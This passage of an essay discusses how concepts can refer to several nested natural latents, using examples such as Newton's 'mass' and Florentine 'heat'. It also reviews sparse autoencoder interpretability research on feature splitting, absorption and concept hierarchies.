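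According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether learning would solve Dretske's problem. Either way, learning would not be enough to determine which of two nested categories a concept refers to, because every cue that indicates a dog also indicates an animal.

### Concepts with no single referent

Bergman suggests accepting that the frog's state has several meanings at once. Words such as "bald" have no exact boundaries, yet people use them successfully because their possible meanings stay within a limited range. The possible meanings of the frog's state are limited too, since nobody thinks it means "distant helicopter". They also have different uses. "Small dark moving thing" describes what the frog can detect, and "food" explains why snapping at such things is worthwhile.

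Bergman doesn't think this ambiguity has to extend to human beliefs, because people connect their beliefs through inference. Someone who says that all Dalmatians are dogs, but not all dogs are Dalmatians, treats the two concepts differently. The frog can't draw such contrasts because it has only one state.

Inference doesn't always prevent ambiguity, however. Lewis accepts that a word sometimes refers equally to two things, and gives the example of "mass" in Newton's physics, which Hartry Field discussed in 1973. Relativity has two quantities where Newton had one. The rest mass of an object is the same at every speed, while its relativistic mass increases with speed:

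relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the speed of the object and c is the speed of light. Newton believed both that mass doesn't depend on speed and that momentum equals mass times velocity. Only rest mass is independent of speed, but the momentum formula is exactly right only for relativistic mass. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton couldn't have noticed the difference.

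Field argued that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both relativistic mass and rest mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

Naturality alone does not settle what Newton's "mass" refers to. Rest mass is what observations of an object at many different speeds have in common, which may be a reason to prefer it. But Newton's formula for momentum is false if "mass" means rest mass, so fit counts against that choice.

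Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey described a similar case in 1983. The members of the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in seventeenth-century Florence, used thermometers in their experiments. But Wiser and Carey argued that these experimenters had a single notion of heat, which combined how hot something is with how much heat it contains. A bath and a cup of water can be at the same temperature, yet the bath will melt far more ice. Field's rule would apply to their word "heat" as follows:

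| Statement | Read as temperature | Read as amount of heat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water gains heat over a fire | true | true | true |
| Cold water loses heat over a fire | false | false | false |
| A bath has more heat than a cup of water at the same thermometer reading | false | true | neither |

Here, temperature and total heat belong to natural latents over different chunks. You can tell the temperature from any region of the bath, but you can't tell how much water there is from one region, so total heat is not natural over regions. If the bath is perfectly insulated, its energy and amount of water stay the same, so the natural latent between an earlier and a later time contains both. Together they determine the temperature, so the latent over regions is nested within the latent over time. The Florentine notion of heat mixed what belongs to one latent with what belongs to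 the other.

If a concept can partially refer to several latents, its best match may be a set of latents rather than a single one. Suppose Alice's word for the gases partially refers to P and partially to (P, A). "You can work it out from region X1" is true of both, so Bob can rely on it. "The two gases share it" is true of P but false of (P, A), so that sentence is neither true nor false. If Bob picked just one of these latents, his translation of the sentence would be true or false, and he would attribute to Alice a more precise belief than she has.

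When the candidates are nested, Bob can recover the least detailed one from any of them. For example, both P and the pair (P, A) give him the pressure. He can't do this with the two kinds of mass, because calculating one from the other requires knowing the object's speed.

### One word in several contexts

Replying to an argument based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, Wentworth said that one word can point to different natural abstractions in different contexts. He added that his hypothesis is about concepts, and that word use is only a useful clue to them.

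Reinikainen quotes Putnam's observation that someone who asks "did you see the lemon" may mean a plastic lemon. Putnam also imagined finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry. He thought that whether they are tigers depends on the context. A zoo might label them tigers, whereas Reinikainen would say they are a different species because they lack tiger ancestry.

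Context can determine which of several nested latents a phrase refers to by indicating which chunks to compare. If Alice and Bob are discussing why the pistons have stopped moving, they are comparing the two gases, so "the state they share" means the pressure. If they are discussing whether the first gas has reached equilibrium, they are comparing regions of that gas, so the same phrase means that gas's pressure and temperature. Similarly, someone who asks "what are they like?" at a breeders' meeting probably means Dalmatians, while a family choosing between a dog and a cat probably means dogs in general.

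Some apparent disagreements disappear once we notice that a word with four possible meanings may have only one in each context. But we still need to explain what makes a context select one chunking rather than another. If the speaker's intention to compare breeds determines the chunking, we need to explain how that intention already distinguishes breeds from species. Context also does little to settle what a person means when naming a tiger for the first time, because the tiger is a cat and an animal in that context too. And it cannot give Newton's "mass" a single meaning, because he relied on both of its meanings within one theory.

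Asking about concepts instead of words helps when a person already has separate latents for Dalmatians, dogs and animals, because each latent can be its own concept and only the word is ambiguous. But the Florentine experimenters had one concept where we have two, so their concept was ambiguous too. Asking them which quantity they meant would not have helped, because they had not yet distinguished the two.

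## Do the features found inside neural networks come at one right level of detail?

Researchers who look inside neural networks often find features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something people recognise, such as women's names or jazz. Wentworth and Lorell cite such features as evidence that very different minds share concepts. If the features came at a single level of detail, they might show which level is the natural one. But researchers have so far found them at many levels, and which ones they find depends partly on settings they choose.

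The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers representing the network's activity at one point, each d is a fixed direction that represents a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and keeps nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts or images that activate it. They choose m, the size of the dictionary, before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats m as distinct from the unknown number of features the network really has.

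### Why broad features go missing

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for punctuation marks may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains, but a narrower one takes over some of its cases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

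Both effects can arise even if the network has the broad concept. Suppose a network uses one direction for "dog" and adds a second for "Dalmatian" when the dog is a Dalmatian. If a tenth of the dogs are Dalmatians, an SAE with these two features needs 1.1 active features per dog on average. If its second feature instead combines both directions, one active feature is enough for any dog. The reconstruction is equally accurate, so training favours the second version, in which the "dog" feature is active only for dogs other than Dalmatians. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature occurs only together with another, absorption reduces the penalty for active features without reducing accuracy.

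### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

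To compare two dictionaries, they inserted features from the larger into the smaller. A better reconstruction meant that the smaller dictionary had lacked that information, while a worse one meant that the combined dictionary was counting the same information twice. They could usually predict the result from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Features tended to help if their similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

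Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. The other 879 mostly represented the same information as features already in the smallest dictionary. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the features had counterparts, so chance differences between training runs explain few of the missing counterparts.

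They also trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from a large dictionary, which broke each direction down into about four of 2,304 simpler components. For example, the components of the Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of similar size. However, they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what the large dictionary contained did not break down this way.

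A larger dictionary may therefore recombine concepts as well as refine them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. They conclude that no single size suits every purpose and advise researchers to choose one to fit the task. When they tested how well a single feature could detect things like the language of a text, the best size varied across datasets.

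### Learning several levels together

The Matryoshka SAE is meant to keep broad and narrow features in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the network's activity on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested groups. Because the first group has to reconstruct activity for Dalmatians without the later features, a "dog" feature in that group must still be active for Dalmatians, even if a later feature represents them specifically.

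They compared it with an ordinary SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features in each. They tested for absorption by checking whether features for a word's first letter failed on particular words.

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activity explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large and the loss of accuracy is small, though training took about 50% longer. Like condensation, the method keeps several levels instead of choosing one, but here the researcher has to choose the five sizes.

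Other tests have been less favourable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured how well dictionaries agreed when training started from different random values. In one comparison on a small language model, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.67 for agreement, while a standard type scored 0.78. If the nested sizes helped each run find the same true hierarchy, we would expect the Matryoshka SAEs to score higher.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE on image models. They linked a narrow feature to a broad one if the broad one was usually active whenever the narrow one was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels. In the nested-dictionary design of Bussmann and colleagues, any gain in specificity from broad features to the narrow ones below them was no greater than chance would give. A different Matryoshka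 design, which nests the number of active features instead, put about a third of its linked features at the third level or deeper, but features hardly became more specific below the second level.

Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which a strongly active narrow feature weakens the broad one without switching it off. Some of the hierarchies had odd groupings, with one putting angels under birds and another putting swimming pools and billiards under "pool". The "pool" hierarchy came from a model trained to match images with text, so it reflects an English word as well as what the images show.

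### Do the broad features come back?

*Tree SAE* (2026) repeats the usual view that larger dictionaries make splitting worse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this is true only up to a point. They assume that a network's activity is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and prove that larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Broad features that disappear in medium-sized dictionaries should therefore return in larger ones.

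They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had counterparts in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features also disappeared and returned as predicted. The table shows how often the feature for words beginning with "a" responded to words with three particular beginnings.

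| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Much splitting may therefore result from allowing too few active features, in which case it would be weak evidence about the network's concepts. The same limit could also explain some of the combined features in GPT-2. The SAE that Leask and colleagues broke down used about 42 active features at a time, while the largest dictionaries in the new study used 128. But nobody has shown that the same thing happens in GPT-2, which may organise information differently from embedding models.

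Peng and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem. If an atomic dictionary exists, any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. The theorem assumes that features occur in every combination up to a certain number. Nested concepts violate this assumption, because "Dalmatian" never occurs without "dog". For nested features, Peng and colleagues prove the weaker result that a large enough SAE recovers which inputs activate each feature. The directions are not unique, because one can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "Dalmatian" direction and make "dog" more active on Dalmatians to compensate. Alice and Bob had a similar freedom in condensation, when she stored A and he stored whether A equals P.

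Even if the theory is right, it doesn't identify one right level of detail. The largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs of a broad feature and a narrower one. Some of these pairs formed chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. If all of these features are atomic, "dog" and "Dalmatian" can both be atomic too.

The study supports the claim that networks share concepts. Of the 131,072 features found for each of the two models, about 11,000 matched closely, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. That is only 8% of each set, although a looser standard for matching raises the share to about 21%.

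### Where splitting stops

As a dictionary grows, its features may keep splitting past any familiar category. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that in a wide enough dictionary, one of the best solutions has a separate feature for every data point, as if each dog had its own concept. But a much smaller dictionary may do equally well. When the data formed a cross, a dictionary with room for 30 features used only four, one for each arm.

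Continuous quantities have no such arms to count. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how SAE features cover a curved structure in pieces, with each feature responding to one region. In real networks the pieces partly overlap. As with colour words, the structure gives little reason to prefer ten pieces to twenty.

Researchers often try several dictionary sizes. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest had broad features that were hard to interpret, while the largest split features and had many that never became active, so the study used 16.

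A more principled approach is to count the bits needed to describe the network's activity, including those that specify which features are active. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses this measure to compare dictionaries of different sizes, and finds that describing an image model's activity takes the fewest bits with features in small blocks, typically of two to four dimensions. But the answer depends on how much error we accept in the description, just as the detail in an approximate natural latent depends on the tolerance.

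### Noise levels as concept levels

Researchers have also studied when data alone can reveal a hierarchy of concepts. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats concepts as hidden variables with a finite number of values, such as a dog's breed or the shape of its eyes. One obstacle is that we could replace two neighbouring variables with a single one whose values are all the combinations of theirs, without changing the probability of any image.

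Kong and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They assume that different hidden variables have different neighbours in the hierarchy, that no variable can be split further under the same rules, and that the lowest-level concepts affect sufficiently different parts of the image. Given these and some further conditions, they prove that one can recover the lowest-level concepts up to renaming, and the hierarchy above them up to a few ambiguities. One ambiguity affects the levels themselves, because the available statistics sometimes can't separate two adjacent hidden variables with the same number of values, and the method then merges them. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, their method scored 0.93 to 0.98 out of 1, against 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method.

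They then applied the idea to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. Increasing noise hides the texture of sand before it hides the beach, so they interpret the model's activity at high noise as representing higher-level concepts. In one test, they added words to the prompt partway through. Adding "dog" worked only at the first step, whereas adding "wide eyes" still worked at step 5, so they placed "dog" at a higher level than "eyes". Heavy noise leaves only the coarser information, much as a longer time gap did for the three flipping bits.

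However, eyes are part of a dog, not a kind of dog. Kong and colleagues could change an animal's species or breed by altering the model's activity at the first step, while later changes affected details such as a collar. Noise levels therefore separated wholes from parts in these examples, but not "dog" from "Dalmatian". Kong and colleagues also say that their theorem guarantees nothing about diffusion models.

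In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) followed this up by training SAEs at three noise levels of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The most active feature covered 53% of the image on average at the highest noise level, 30% at the middle one and 27% at the lowest. In a picture of a cat, features covered the whole face at the highest level, the centre of the face at the middle one, and the eyes or mouth at the lowest. The hierarchy again depended on the number of active features. With too many, it was too dense to interpret, and with too few, it no longer explained the cat's face.

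Their new theorem also requires data that separates the concepts. If knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn one fused concept. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) similarly shows that comparing two classes can separate the concepts that distinguish them, so what one can learn depends on which classes one compares. Chunks play a similar role in natural latents, where comparing Dalmatians with other Dalmatians reveals more than comparing them with poodles.

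For text, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a similar result one level at a time. Within each level, it groups configurations that lead to the same predictions and keeps the coarsest such grouping. A natural latent is likewise the smallest variable that mediates between its chunks. This rule determines how much detail to keep within a level, but the theorem recovers every level, so neither identifies the level a word would name.

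### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments measures mediation or redundancy. An SAE processes one pattern of activity at a time, without dividing the world into chunks, so its training doesn't favor information shared between chunks over information found in only one. An SAE trained on measurements of the two connected gases could use some of its features for molecular noise in a single region, which a natural latent would leave out. When "dog" splits into breeds, that shows researchers must choose a level at which to describe the network. It doesn't show that either feature is a natural latent, let alone that the word could name either of two natural latents.

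A direct test would divide the data into chunks, such as the first and second halves of a document. A feature is redundant if we can work out its value from either half alone. It mediates between the halves if, once we know the feature, the first half no longer helps us predict the second. A feature for the document's topic might be redundant but fail to mediate, because the halves also share names, style and a line of argument. We could then repeat the test with different chunks, first using texts about one breed and then texts about several, to see whether a different feature passes.

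There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on the features of a trained network. The closest is Kirchner's work on condensation. Kirchner looked for language model features shared by several positions in a passage, but did not compare nested concepts such as "dog" and "Dalmatian".
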